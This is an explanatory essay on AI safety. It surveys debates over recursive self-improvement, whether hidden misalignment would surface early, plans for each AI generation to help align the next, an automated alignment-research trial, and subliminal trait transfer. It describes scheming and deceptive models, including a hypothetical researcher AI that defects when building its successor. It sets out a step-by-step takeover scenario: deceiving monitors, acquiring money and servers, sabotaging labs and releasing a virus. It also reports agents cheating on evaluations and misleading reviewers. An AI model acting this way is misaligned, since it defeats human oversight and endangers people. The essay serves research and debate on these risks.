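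Barak thinks the division into Before and After is too sharp. He expects a long sequence of models, each a little more capable than the last and trusted with a little more. If models tended to pursue goals of their own in secret, he would expect some to do it clumsily and cause visible harm well before any could take over the world. Current models do nothing perfectly, so he sees no reason to expect perfect concealment. A model would also have to care so much about a distant takeover that it passed up every smaller gain and waited for a successor to act on its behalf. Barak does not think safety will come by default. He thinks humanity will have many chances but may waste them all.

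He adds that many copies of models from several companies run at once, and that some would probably reveal a hidden aim. Suppose each of a thousand copies has a 0.5% chance of doing so. If the slips are independent, the chance that none of the copies reveals its aim is only 0.7%. But copies of one model share the same parameters and training, so whatever prevents one from slipping may prevent the others too, and the chance that none does could be much higher.

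One commenter described how a fault could stay invisible even if AI improved smoothly. In the commenter's example, an AI's chance of taking over rises by one percentage point a day, and it will try once it believes the chance has reached 23%. Its behaviour looks fine for 22 days. A cautious company might fool it into believing its chances are 5 points better than they are, so it acts on day 18, when its real chance is 18%. The company would probably contain the attempt and learn that the fault exists. It would still have to make a model that does not try on day 23 or later, and the commenter had no idea how.

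Another commenter pointed out that researchers can study only the deceptive models they catch, which may differ in important ways from the ones they miss. Commercial incentives could add to the problem by pushing companies to train directly against each bad behaviour they observe. Observed misbehaviour may then fall to zero while its cause remains. A model that was waiting to act on hidden goals might also pass them to its successors through the training data it writes for them.

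The failures that developers have found so far, such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, fit Barak's expectation that bad behaviour will show itself early, but they cannot show how much developers have missed. Barak gives good reasons to doubt that a fault would stay perfectly hidden through many generations, but his argument weakens if only a few generations separate visibly flawed models from dangerous ones. Some of MIRI's other critics also think time matters. In the comments on *The problem*, a statement of MIRI's position, one reader judged that three years of work with near-human AI would make an AI takeover look about a third as likely. That figure is a guess, but the two sides would need to know how much difference such a period would make.

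### When correction stops working

Beth also worries about Alfonso's plan because steering fins push against the air and may stop working once the rocket is high enough. A pilot already on a good course could still make small adjustments, but one who had gone badly wrong could not turn round.

*Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) makes the corresponding argument about AI. Developers who find a fault today can return to an earlier model, retrain the faulty one or pause. Lermen argues that a misaligned system with strongly superhuman abilities might misrepresent its intentions, resist retraining and prevent anyone from replacing it. He calls this an unrecoverable alignment failure, in which none of the three remedies would "obviously remain available".

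He expects automated research to make such a failure more likely, because it would produce more output than people can read and speed up capabilities work more than alignment work. He also doubts that detection would be enough, since researchers could correctly detect that a model is scheming and still not know the cause or how to fix it.

Lermen sketches one path to an unrecoverable failure. In this scenario, a system is far more capable than its developers believe, and it disables or deceives the tools that monitor it. The tools then understate how fast its capability is growing and overstate how fast its alignment is improving. The system obtains cryptocurrency and rents servers elsewhere, so that shutting down one site no longer stops it. It breaks into rival laboratories' data centres and sabotages their projects. Finally, it secures its own power supply with robots and releases an engineered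 virus, which makes a coordinated shutdown less likely.

The early steps have precedents. Lermen cites cases in which AI systems mined cryptocurrency or exploited flaws in automated financial contracts, and controlled tests in which a model copied itself to another server and started running there. He acknowledges that the later steps require abilities that current models lack. The precedents also happened separately, while his scenario requires every step to succeed in sequence without anyone intervening. The scenario shows how a failure could become permanent, but it does not include an estimate of how likely that is.

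Critics of this argument reply that losing control would not be a single event. Barak notes that models will probably gain skill in hacking, biology and other dangerous fields at different times, and that people will be using AI to defend themselves throughout. Joe Carlsmith, in *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, partly a critique of Yudkowsky and Soares, wants developers to control AI systems' options as well as their motivations. A model with flawed goals is easier to correct if it cannot access outside servers, money or the software that monitors it. Such limits keep the older remedies available for longer, but they may fail as models get better at evading them.

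Lermen's argument implies that correction has an unknown deadline, even if it works now. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to people climbing a ladder in the dark. Each rung pays five times as much as the one below, but the top rung explodes and kills everyone, and nobody knows which rung is the top. Barak replies that experience with AI so far does not suggest such a ladder. A company that accepts Barak's view can keep advancing its AI while it watches for growing failures. A company that takes Lermen's possibility seriously would need evidence that the next step is safe before taking it, because there might be no chance to correct a failure afterward.

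Competition can also rule out a pause. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Vincent Conitzer (2026) models two developers who each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting gives a developer a benefit of 1 and does expected damage of r to both developers. If the damage adds up when both start, each developer gains 1 − r by starting, whatever the other does, so both start if r is below 1. When r is between 0.5 and 1, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, because both start even though both would be better off if neither did.

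Conitzer also considers the case where a second project adds no risk, for instance because self-improvement either always destroys humanity or never does. In that case, a developer whose rival has already started loses nothing by joining.

| Damage from one project (r) | Does a second project add to the damage? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | Yes | Both start, and both gain |
| 0.75 | Yes | Both start, though both would prefer that neither did |
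| 1.5 | Yes | Neither starts |
| 1.5 | No | Either both start or neither does |

In the last case, two developers who both think the project is a terrible idea can still end up pursuing it. Conitzer suggests that they might drift into this because everyone is used to pushing ahead with less dangerous AI. They could also agree not to pursue it, and neither would then have a reason to break the agreement. The model leaves out important factors, such as differences between the developers and the chance to learn from early steps, but it shows that a developer's ability to pause depends partly on what it expects its rivals to do.

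### When people cannot judge the result

Conitzer thinks people have not even settled what they are worried about. In October 2026 he joined a working group at an event run by FAR.AI, an AI safety non-profit. The group was to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. One member declined to take part because he could not imagine a reasonable list. The others were sceptical too, but over two sessions they filled a spreadsheet with conditions. Some were concrete, such as reducing society's vulnerability to hacking. One was to make sure the AI would not take over most of the universe by sending out space probes. The most demanding was to understand deeply how to align more advanced AI with what is good for humanity.

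People who attend an AI safety event are not a representative sample, and they were compiling a list rather than voting on one. Conitzer's explanation for the spread is more interesting than the spread itself. He thinks that the members were imagining different outcomes, and he describes three levels:

- At the first level, AI becomes a far stronger version of what exists today. It hacks systems and proves theorems with ease, but acts on the physical world only through existing connections.
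- At the second, it acts in the physical world directly, perhaps by running factories that build robots and more factories. People can still understand its reasoning.
- At the third, it understands the world through concepts that people cannot grasp. They see the world changing but cannot tell what is really happening.

Each level calls for different preparations. Stronger cybersecurity might be enough for the first but would do little about the third. Conitzer notes that Favaro and Clark, writing for Anthropic, expect ordinary bottlenecks to set the pace of life for most people even after AI achieves recursive improvement, which does not sound like the third level. He says he does not know how anyone would argue that the third level will or will not happen.

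The third level would undermine feedback itself. Conitzer compares it to asking a dog whether the family should move to Japan or to Turkey. A dog can give useful feedback on whether to have dinner or go to the park first, but it cannot compare two countries it has never seen. Even after the move, it barely understands what happened, let alone what the alternative would have been. An AI might sincerely want people's opinions of its plans and still learn nothing useful from them. Every remedy in Millidge's proposal assumes that someone can recognise a bad result, so a cooperative AI and a long pause would not help much here.

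Some people reply that human intelligence is universal, meaning that people can understand anything given enough time. Conitzer is unsure, and suggests that quantum physics may already be near the limit of human intuition. Others might reply more modestly that people could judge results without following the reasons behind them, just as a dog in a new home can still show that it is hungry or in pain. Feedback of that kind might rule out some terrible outcomes, but it comes after the decision and cannot show that a much better option existed.

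People may lose control of the process well before the third level. Conitzer gives the example of a judge deciding on bail after an opaque AI has labelled the defendant "high-risk". He doubts that people will overrule a superhuman AI's endorsement of an even more capable successor if experienced judges defer to simple software on familiar questions. He also doubts that people can hand the whole problem to AI, because building a fully automated alignment researcher would be the last alignment work they did, and they would have to do it without understanding the outcomes they were trying to prevent.

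### Impossible in principle or inadequate now

Few of these critics claim that nobody could ever monitor and steer such a process. Yudkowsky wrote in 2022 that people were not on course to solve alignment in practice and in time, but said he was not claiming that it was impossible in principle. He and Soares note that engineers with strong theories and robust tools sometimes succeed at the first attempt in conditions they could not test, but they argue that AI research lacks both. Lermen writes that it is unclear whether anyone can obtain a reliable automated overseer, and calls for more research. Conitzer argues that nobody can assert that recursive self-improvement is safe while people do not understand its risks.

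A smaller group holds that control is impossible in principle. They argue that control always needs a feedback loop that detects and corrects errors, and that no such loop could contain the worldwide effects of machinery that learns and sustains itself. Over time, they say, selection would favour whatever helped the machinery persist, regardless of what its makers intended. Tamsin Leake, replying on the Effective Altruism Forum, found the argument's terms too vague to assess because they did not specify what people would have to detect and correct, or what kind of feedback loop was meant. Leake also replied that a powerful aligned AI would notice the danger from selection and act to prevent it. That reply assumes an aligned AI already exists, but the demand for clearer terms is fair. The impossibility claim remains much less well supported than the claim that present methods are inadequate.

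The two claims call for different responses. If control were impossible, better monitoring would only make people overconfident, and the only safe course would be never to start. If present methods are merely inadequate, better theory and tools could fix that, and the sceptics should be able to say what evidence would persuade them. Barak complains that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to leave no room for such evidence, since they could dismiss any success with today's models as coming from Before. The commenter who had asked for nearly zero failures proposed another test, which is whether people can completely understand how GPT-2 Small works, a 2019 language model that is tiny by current standards. The commenter said that passing this test would substantially change their expectations, though probably not their overall view.

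## The case for having each AI generation help check the next

Some people take a position between Millidge's and his critics'. They hope that if present methods are too weak to steer AI research, AI systems can help people build better ones. They accept that people will soon be unable to read, let alone check, every result of automated research. They propose that developers first establish that one model is trustworthy, then use it to help assess a slightly more capable successor, which would then help assess the model after that.

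### How the chain would work

Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, describe a version of this plan to criticise it. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. In their version, developers start with a model, Agent 0, and confirm that it is not scheming, meaning that it does not covertly and strategically pursue a hidden objective. Copies of Agent 0 then work with human researchers to align Agent 1. This work produces an overall safety assessment, which uses all the evidence to estimate how likely it is that Agent 1 is not scheming. If that likelihood is high enough, the developers deploy Agent 1, which then helps assess Agent 2.

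If Agent 1 is going to do safety research, developers also need to know whether they will be able to judge that research well enough to assess Agent 2.

In *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, argues for aiming at this kind of help. He borrows the term "alignment MVP" (minimum viable product) for AI that can safely do every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as the top human experts. He argues that building one is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence. If people can manage only an alignment MVP, which might be the case, it would give them fast, expert help with the remaining work on aligning a superintelligence. AI companies already plan to reach superintelligence this way, by automating more and more of the work that makes models capable.

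People could stay involved in research done by an alignment MVP. Carlsmith uses "hand-off" only for the point where people no longer contribute anything meaningful to the safety or quality of the research. Before then, they could evaluate the work as it comes in and intervene only when they find a problem.

Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, is more willing to plan for handing control to AI. In *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* (2025), he writes that his goal is to put himself out of a job. He thinks developers may hand over control without ever deciding to, because a researcher who has to approve the results of 10,000 four-hour tasks every day cannot really check them, even if that researcher is formally in charge.

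Clymer compares AI agents that do research with the people they would replace, who also make mistakes and leak secrets, rather than with a standard of perfect safety. He argues that handing the work to the agents improves safety if they are both more capable and more trustworthy than those people. Developers could test capability fairly directly, for example by removing all 2024 safety research from a model's training data and seeing whether the model rediscovers the results. Clymer expects trustworthiness to be much harder to establish.

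### What the chain depends on

The first model has to be trustworthy because later generations depend partly on its work. A commenter on *How might we safely pass the buck to AI* imagined an AI researcher that intends to do its six-month tasks safely and defect only when it gets to build its successor. Its record would look excellent until then. The commenter hoped that developers might detect the thought of defecting, which would depend on tools for reading a model's reasoning. Anthropic expects the first models that could automate much of AI research to also be the first to take on important alignment projects alone, so there may be little time to establish a record on less important work.

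Nobody has agreed on how trustworthy an AI must be for this work. The alignment researchers interviewed for Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* knew of no public benchmark for whether a model is ready to do safety research independently. Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, is hopeful about building an automated researcher that people can trust more than themselves. But he conceded in January 2026 that the field was still working on "easy mode", because its models were not really superhuman. Seth Herd of the Astera Institute told the magazine that good behaviour in a chatbot is very little evidence about how a far more capable system would behave on its own.

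The gap between one model and the next also has to stay small. Clymer argues that a model that behaves safely in tests will probably behave safely in similar work, unless it is faking. If the work changes only a little at each step, the agents can keep extending the tests to match. He compares alignment to a ball in a bowl. The ball rolls back after a small push, just as the agents can find and repair whatever a small change breaks, but a large push knocks it out. Clymer says he does not know whether the comparison holds in practice.

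Smaller steps also mean more steps. Suppose each assessment has a 95% chance of being right and one wrong assessment spoils all the later ones. The chance that ten in a row are right is about 60%. If developers make each step half as large and take twenty, each assessment has to be right about 97.5% of the time to keep the same odds. Smaller steps therefore help only if they make each assessment more reliable by at least that much, or if later models can find and repair earlier mistakes.

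Those repairs are more likely if the agents do not all share the same failings. Clymer worries that a bad idea could spread through a population of identical copies, with no human overseer left to notice it. He would want the agents' failings to be about as varied as people's, so that some agents could catch what others missed. That condition is hard to meet for a company whose researchers are mostly copies of one model.

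### Which research people can check

The plan also works only if somebody can tell good safety research from bad. Carlsmith thinks the difficulty of doing this depends heavily on the kind of research, and he distinguishes three kinds.

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number-go-up" | Whether a clear score improved | Reducing how often a model flatters its users |
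| "Normal science" | Experiments, testable predictions and mathematics | Finding out whether training on insecure code makes a model misaligned |
| "Conceptual research" | Thinking and arguing, with no decisive test available in time | Writing an overall safety case |

Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating alignment research that works like normal science, because people have a good record of judging such work. Alignment researchers have an advantage over biologists because they can freely inspect and alter the systems they study and run experiments at computer speed. He is less optimistic about conceptual research, where experts have argued for centuries without settling much. He distinguishes the two by how people can test an idea, so Einstein's theory of relativity counts as normal science despite being a great conceptual advance, because people could check its predictions.

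When people cannot judge a piece of work directly, they can sometimes judge how it came about. An employer's code review might miss bugs that a programmer deliberately hid, but it is still good enough if it catches honest mistakes and the employer has other reasons to think the programmer is honest. People could likewise trust some AI research that they cannot fully evaluate if they understood how the model behaves. They might train a model on physics problems of difficulty 1, test whether it also does well at difficulty 2, and use the result as evidence about how it does at difficulty 3, which they cannot mark.

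One reader of the essay objected that this test may not distinguish a model that has learned to do good research from one that has learned to do research that looks good to people. Both would do well at levels 1 and 2, where people can grade the answers, but only the first would do well at level 3. Carlsmith's method needs further evidence to separate them, such as a reliable look at the model's reasoning.

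Carlsmith proposes automating the empirical research first and using it to learn how to judge the rest. For instance, researchers could withhold recent results in string theory from a model, then see whether physicists from other fields can use the model to reproduce them. They could also plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether a debate between two AI systems helps people find them. These experiments would show how far AI help can extend human judgement. He doubts that it can do so indefinitely, and notes that a large team of untrained online workers would probably fail to evaluate new work in string theory, however cleverly someone divided up the task.

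All of this assumes that the models are not scheming. A scheming model could withhold its best work, sabotage the work it hands over, or behave well only on problems that people can grade. Carlsmith would want to prevent or detect the scheming. The remaining option is to extract good research from a model known to be hostile, which he finds "quite scary". He also thinks the plan could fail simply because companies do not give it enough time, money or computing power, so he still wants them to be able to slow down.

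### Anthropic's trial on ten known failures

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and the University of California, Berkeley tested automated alignment research on problems with clear scores. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, asked AI agents to find training methods that would reduce ten faults in existing models:

- agreeing with a user's mistaken belief (sycophancy)
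- complying with a harmful request in disguise (a jailbreak)
- obeying instructions hidden in a document or a tool's output (prompt injection)
- seeking power for gratuitous advantage
- stating something the model has internally represented as false (deception)
- making claims that a given source does not support (hallucination)
- letting a person's demographic group shape the content
- revealing private information
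- exploiting a stand-in for the goal instead of doing what the user wants (reward hacking)
- answering confidently instead of admitting uncertainty

For each fault, the researchers chose a small open model (2 to 7 billion parameters) that had plenty of room to improve. Four Claude agents first surveyed the published research. Five more, all running Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. In each round, an agent read the survey and a shared leaderboard, compared several ideas, and wrote up its favourite as a short paper before seeing any results. One monitor, also Claude Opus 4.8, read the code to check that the method did not copy answers from a stronger model or use test data. Another checked that the paper described the code accurately. The agent then trained the target model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, and a separate program scored the result.

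The score came from three to five benchmarks per fault. For each benchmark, the researchers calculated how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect score the new method had closed:

share closed = (new score − original score) ÷ (1 − original score)

A method that raises a score from 0.6 to 0.8 closes half the gap. The researchers combined the benchmark results using a geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third therefore scores zero, whereas an ordinary average would give it 40%. This pushed the agents towards methods that worked on every version of the problem. The researchers also disqualified any method that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions.

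The agents made progress on all ten faults. Their best method for each fault also beat the original model on a benchmark no agent had seen, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. The researchers then ran Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour and a judge scores the conversation. The treated models did better in almost every comparison. In separate week-long runs on models with 32 and 72 billion parameters, agents worked directly on improving Petri scores and reduced all ten faults together.

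The test for side effects was fairly weak. Scores for following instructions fell for all ten faults, and for five of them the drop was 9.5 to 12 points out of 100. The methods still passed because the check used so few questions that it could only detect drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that passing rules out a collapse but does not show that nothing changed. These drops matter more than a small loss in mathematics would, because doing what users ask is a large part of what alignment is for.

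For comparison, 28 human researchers contributed 30 ideas covering seven of the ten faults. They had worked in technical AI safety for 2.5 years on average, and each had written a paper on at least one of the faults. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the research team implemented and scored. The best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven faults, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to overtake it. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour.

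The comparison favours the agents because they could see a score and try again, while the people submitted one idea and never learned how it did. The winning AI result was also the best of about 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose the benchmarks, agents search for methods, and people refine the results.

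The team also gave some agents a human-written idea to start from, and those agents did no better than the ones that chose their own direction. But every agent had read the published human research. When the team removed the literature survey in one run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, so most of the gap stayed open either way. A single run is weak evidence, but it suggests the agents still depended on earlier human work.

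The experiment closest to the generational plan used one frontier model to train another. Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had received some initial alignment-related training but not most of Anthropic's usual alignment process. Opus 4.8 is slightly more capable than Sonnet 5, scoring 158 to 156 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not change the training method. In about 60 hours it tried more than 50 datasets, and the best one brought the model to 65% on the Petri audits, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8 after full alignment training. The best dataset contained only about 2,400 examples, at least a hundred times fewer than some published alignment pipelines use.

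This is encouraging for the idea that a model can help align a slightly stronger one. But here, as in the week-long runs, the agent was trying to improve the model's Petri score, whereas in the experiments on single faults Petri was an independent test. The 65% audit score may therefore overstate how close the model came to the released one in other respects. The researchers also did not ask Sonnet 5 to judge whether the finished model was safe to trust with the next round, which is what the chain most needs.

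A later check found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), mostly by resubmitting an unchanged model in the hope of a luckier score. In eight attempts, agents misled the reviewer about a forbidden plan. None of the 39 attempts became a method that the team reported. Chen and colleagues warn that these agents were not trying hard to escape detection, and that a model more determined to score well might manipulate the evaluation itself.

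The main limitation is that the agents need a benchmark to improve on. Some failures have no benchmark because they are new, or because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. Other failures may appear only during days of independent work, which would make a 30-minute experiment much longer. Alignment research could then fall behind capabilities research, where feedback is easier to get. The researchers also did not test whether the repairs survive heavy reinforcement learning on other tasks, which a real model would go through.

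Anthropic's blog version, which describes the benchmarks as objective, is titled *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The paper's title omits "reliably" and limits the claim to well-characterised failures, which fits the evidence better.

### Errors that nobody intended

Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if no model ever cheats or schemes. They are concerned with an outcome in which the research looks convincing and the overall safety assessment is favourable, but both are wrong. They set aside sabotage and the case where researchers know they have found no way to align the next model.

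The argument starts from a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task, such as proving a theorem or writing code for an experiment, has a clear standard of success. A fuzzy task has none, and reasonable experts may disagree about the answer. Some fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph contains a bus even if they can't define exactly what a bus is. Others are hard to supervise because human judgement about them is systematically flawed. For decades, nineteenth-century physicists widely and wrongly believed that light travelled through an invisible "aether".

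Alignment research includes many such difficult tasks. For example, researchers have to rely on proxies and then judge how much the proxies reveal. Even work that looks clear-cut involves such judgements. An agent that writes automated attacks on a model has to decide which behaviours to look for, how to build the scenarios and how to interpret the responses. This makes it harder to draw Carlsmith's line between research that people can check and research they cannot.

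An assessment could go wrong at two levels. In an output-level failure, an individual piece of research is wrong and nobody notices. For example, an agent might conclude that a model is honest from a test that doesn't measure honesty. In an aggregation-level failure, each piece of research is sound within its stated uncertainty, but people or agents combine the pieces badly. For example, ten papers might provide evidence that the next model is not scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how models come to behave as they do. If that theory is wrong, all ten conclusions may be wrong, so anyone who treats the papers as independent evidence will be far too confident.

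Human research has both problems. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why the errors may be harder to spot when AI does the work:

- Training rewards AI systems for work that people approve of, so the errors that remain tend to be the ones people miss.
- AI systems make mistakes that a person would not. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model under examination that it is taking a test.
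- Copies of a model share their parameters, data and training, so their mistakes are more likely to coincide.
- Agents produce much more research, which makes hidden connections between results harder to trace and puts reviewers under pressure to hurry.
- The solutions for a superintelligence may rest on arguments that no person can follow.

Anthropic's trial gives some support to the third reason. On sycophancy, 98% of the methods the agents proposed trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this to the dominant approach in the published research, so the similarity may come as much from human habits as from shared parameters. Their monitor was also the same model as the agents it monitored, so it could easily share their blind spots.

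The evidence for the first reason is less direct. Bowkis and colleagues cite figures from the companies' own tests, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks and GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished a task in 29% of samples. These figures show that models produce misleading work when they cannot do a task. But people caught those errors, and the argument is about errors that people would miss. The paper does not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research. Automation can also remove some human errors. For example, Anthropic's agents had to describe each method before they saw its result, which stopped them from inventing an explanation afterwards.

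Most sciences recover from their mistakes because later experiments expose them. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers cannot count on this, since an overly favourable assessment could lead developers to deploy a dangerous model before anyone finds the error. This is right for models that could do irreversible harm but too strong for weaker ones, whose developers have repeatedly found and corrected failures during use. While models are still too weak to do irreversible harm, developers could learn how often their assessments are wrong, but only if they record their predictions and check them against what happened.

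One of the two ways the paper considers to train agents for work that people cannot judge well is to train them on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, as in Carlsmith's example of the physics problems. An agent that learns to predict the results of honesty tests might also become good at designing them. But it may only learn to predict flawed tests, and nobody can confirm that the skill transferred without some way to judge the harder task. Researchers would need either a theory that predicts how models generalise or better ways to evaluate the hard work directly.

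The other remedy is scalable oversight, which means using AI to extend people's ability to supervise. A hard question might break down into smaller ones that people can answer, or two AI systems might debate it until they narrow their disagreement to one point that a person can settle. Some of the smaller questions will still require judgement, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model reveals about the next real one. Existing methods also have no good way to combine the answers when their uncertainties are connected, and an overall safety assessment depends on combining them.

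Bowkis and colleagues propose experiments on both problems. One idea is to have agents condense a large body of research into a few new studies that preserve as much of its information as possible. A separate agent would try to predict the original conclusions from the new studies, and they would be scored on how well it did. People would have less to read and fewer connections to trace, but they would have to trust that the score measured what mattered.

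### From known failures to unknown ones

Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly in response to Bowkis's argument, because a benchmark fixed in advance leaves less to a reviewer's judgement. The researchers still had to decide whether each benchmark measured the right thing, so they read about 25 examples and 25 model responses from each candidate before accepting it. People therefore did much of the work that needed judgement before the agents started, which was possible because they already knew what the faults looked like.

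The unseen benchmarks do not test for unfamiliar faults either. The researchers required each one to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents were working on, in a new setting. They note that lying under pressure and lying on instruction are different problems, and that fixing one may not fix the other. The trial provides good evidence that a fix can carry over to new situations, but very little evidence about whether it carries over to new faults. Even transfer to new situations depended on using a variety of benchmarks, because methods the agents developed against a single one did not generalise.

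Fixing one fault can also make another worse. Chen and colleagues cite work in which training a model to answer consistently entrenched its existing misaligned tendencies. In the experiment with Sonnet 5, they rejected any data that significantly worsened one of the ten faults they measured, but they could not screen out data that worsened a fault they weren't measuring. In terms of the earlier example, automated researchers may greatly increase the correction strength for deviations that people can measure and leave it at zero for the others.

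Once people have noticed a fault and built several good tests for it, agents may be able to find a partial remedy in a couple of days, which would be useful. Noticing the fault and building the tests would then be the slow part. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the history of past generations to forecast which failures the next one will have, using only what developers knew at the time. Developers could check these forecasts against failures that surprised them. They could also take ten known faults, have agents work on nine, and then measure the tenth. That would be closer to a test of unknown failures than another benchmark for the same ten.

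Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing the reviewers too. One team would have an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers, and another team would try to find them with AI assistance. The share of errors missed would help measure a danger that has so far been supported mostly by argument, although planted errors may be easier to find than those an agent makes unintentionally.

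## Whether errors grow or shrink from one generation to the next

Anthropic's warning that misalignment could compound holds only if faults grow when nobody corrects them. In experiments so far, faults have sometimes grown and sometimes shrunk, depending largely on how developers trained each new model.

### How one model shapes the next

A model influences its successors partly through the research it recommends. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, distinguishes judging whether a proposed line of research is sound from deciding which questions deserve study. A benchmark called SoundnessBench tests the first skill. It uses 1,099 proposals reconstructed from papers submitted to a machine learning conference, and compares models' verdicts with the reviewers' scores. The twelve frontier models tested were generally too optimistic. A laboratory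 that relied on one of them would pursue more weak ideas, and the next model would build on the results.

Deciding what to study is harder to test. The survey describes a failure it calls "frame lock-in", in which the research is honest and carefully measured but its question is no longer worth answering. The scores cannot reveal this because none of them measures whether the question is worth answering. Earlier work can also narrow later work without any change to a model's parameters. In one study the survey cites, agents that could read records of earlier failures made faster progress on open-ended tasks, but the records sometimes kept a capable agent from trying a different approach.

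Developers also reuse tests and reward signals, so a flaw in one can affect later models too. Suppose a grader gives slightly higher marks to confident answers. The first model becomes a little too confident, and if the developers keep the grader, it pushes the next model the same way. The problem gets worse when a model grades itself. The survey cites work on models whose rewards depended on their own confidence. Training strengthened the mistakes they were most confident about.

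Models also help select their successors' training data, as in the earlier example of FineWeb-Edu. Yang and colleagues report that FineWeb-Edu's classifier cut 1.3 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) to 280 billion. A newer system, Craw4LLM, uses a model's scores earlier, to decide which web pages to collect. It reached over 95% of the best achievable performance after visiting 21% of the pages. These methods make training better or cheaper, but a blind spot in the scoring model could remove the text that a successor would need to overcome it.

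### The pull towards work that is easy to score

Automated research tends to concentrate on problems with a clear score. *MetaRSI / RSI2* (2026) classified 45 self-improving systems and found that 69% improve against a target a machine can check, such as a test suite or an answer key. Even the systems that report results on scientific benchmarks fall into this group.

Lermen argues that automation will speed up capabilities research more than alignment research. A program passes its tests or fails them, and a model cannot easily fake a correct answer to a mathematics problem, so developers can train directly on the results. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks, the best published score rose from about 20% in 2024 to more than 85% by early 2026. Alignment researchers want models to have properties such as honesty and willingness to accept correction, which are hard to define and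 even harder to score. They also face conceptual questions that capabilities researchers can mostly ignore, such as what a system should do when two people with authority over it give conflicting instructions.

Suppose a new model needs 12 months of capabilities work and 12 months of safety work, and automation makes any work with a clear score six times faster. If all of the capabilities work has a clear score, it now takes 2 months. If only half of the safety work does, that half takes 1 month and the other half still takes 6. A company that moves on after 2 months could have finished all the safety work with clear scores, and its safety measurements would look excellent, even though it had done only a sixth of the safety work that needs judgement.

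Lermen does not measure the two speeds, and the contrast is less sharp in practice than in his argument. Anthropic's trial on ten known faults showed that agents can make progress on alignment problems that have good benchmarks, and capabilities researchers also make choices that no test can settle. But the agents in that trial depended on people to choose the benchmarks, which supports his concern about problems that have no benchmarks.

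Chen, Wang and Qu rank the signals that an automated system can learn from. The most reliable ones cover the fewest tasks.

| Signal, from most to least reliable | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Formal verifier | A program that checks mathematical proofs | Few tasks have one |
| Execution feedback | Running code against a set of tests | Wrong code can still pass |
| Learned judge | A model that grades answers | Limited by the judge's own ability, and open to exploitation |
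| Intrinsic signal | A model's confidence in its own answer | Cheapest to produce and easiest to game |

The survey finds that systems tend to improve most where the signals are most reliable, though it presents this as a qualitative pattern, not a measured law. It also describes the Mirror Loop study, an experiment at the bottom of the ranking, in which models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds without outside feedback. The amount of new information per round fell by 55% as the models increasingly reworded what they already had. When they received a single outside check in the third round, they began adding new information again.

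Setting the direction of research is the hardest case. A model that judges proposals has only weak signals to learn from. The ranking doesn't cover choosing the question, because every signal in it depends on a target that somebody has already chosen. If companies automate wherever they have good signals, they will automate this choice last or automate it badly.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

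A fault can also pass to another model through data that looks harmless. In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model could transmit a preference through lists of numbers, an effect they called subliminal learning. In the basic experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves owls and ask it to continue sequences of numbers. They remove any answer that contains anything other than numbers, then use the rest to train a "student" that starts as a copy of the same original model. The student becomes more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The team also reported that models could transmit misalignment, and that transmission could occur through computer code and written reasoning.

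An independent replication reproduced the effect, though not in every model. Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, trained each student on 10,000 filtered answers and compared it with a student whose teacher had no special preference. They found a strong effect in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B, a weaker one in Google's Gemma 3 and almost none in Mistral's Ministral 8B. Preferences for politicians transmitted more strongly than preferences for animals. Donald Trump was named in about 78% of one Qwen student's answers, compared with 0.06% of the comparison student's. The effect sometimes reversed, and students became less likely to name the elephant, dog or tiger after training on numbers from a teacher that preferred that animal.

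Inspecting the numbers would not have revealed the problem. A simple statistical classifier could barely distinguish a teacher's numbers from ordinary ones, scoring 0.53 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. The training also had an unintended effect on Qwen, which had declined 20–25% of questions about favourite politicians beforehand and declined fewer afterwards.

Even a developer who knew the teacher's fault might test the student for the wrong fault. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) measured how a teacher's trait affects a set of possible traits in the student. Related traits tended to change together, and sometimes the student acquired a related trait more strongly than the one the teacher had.

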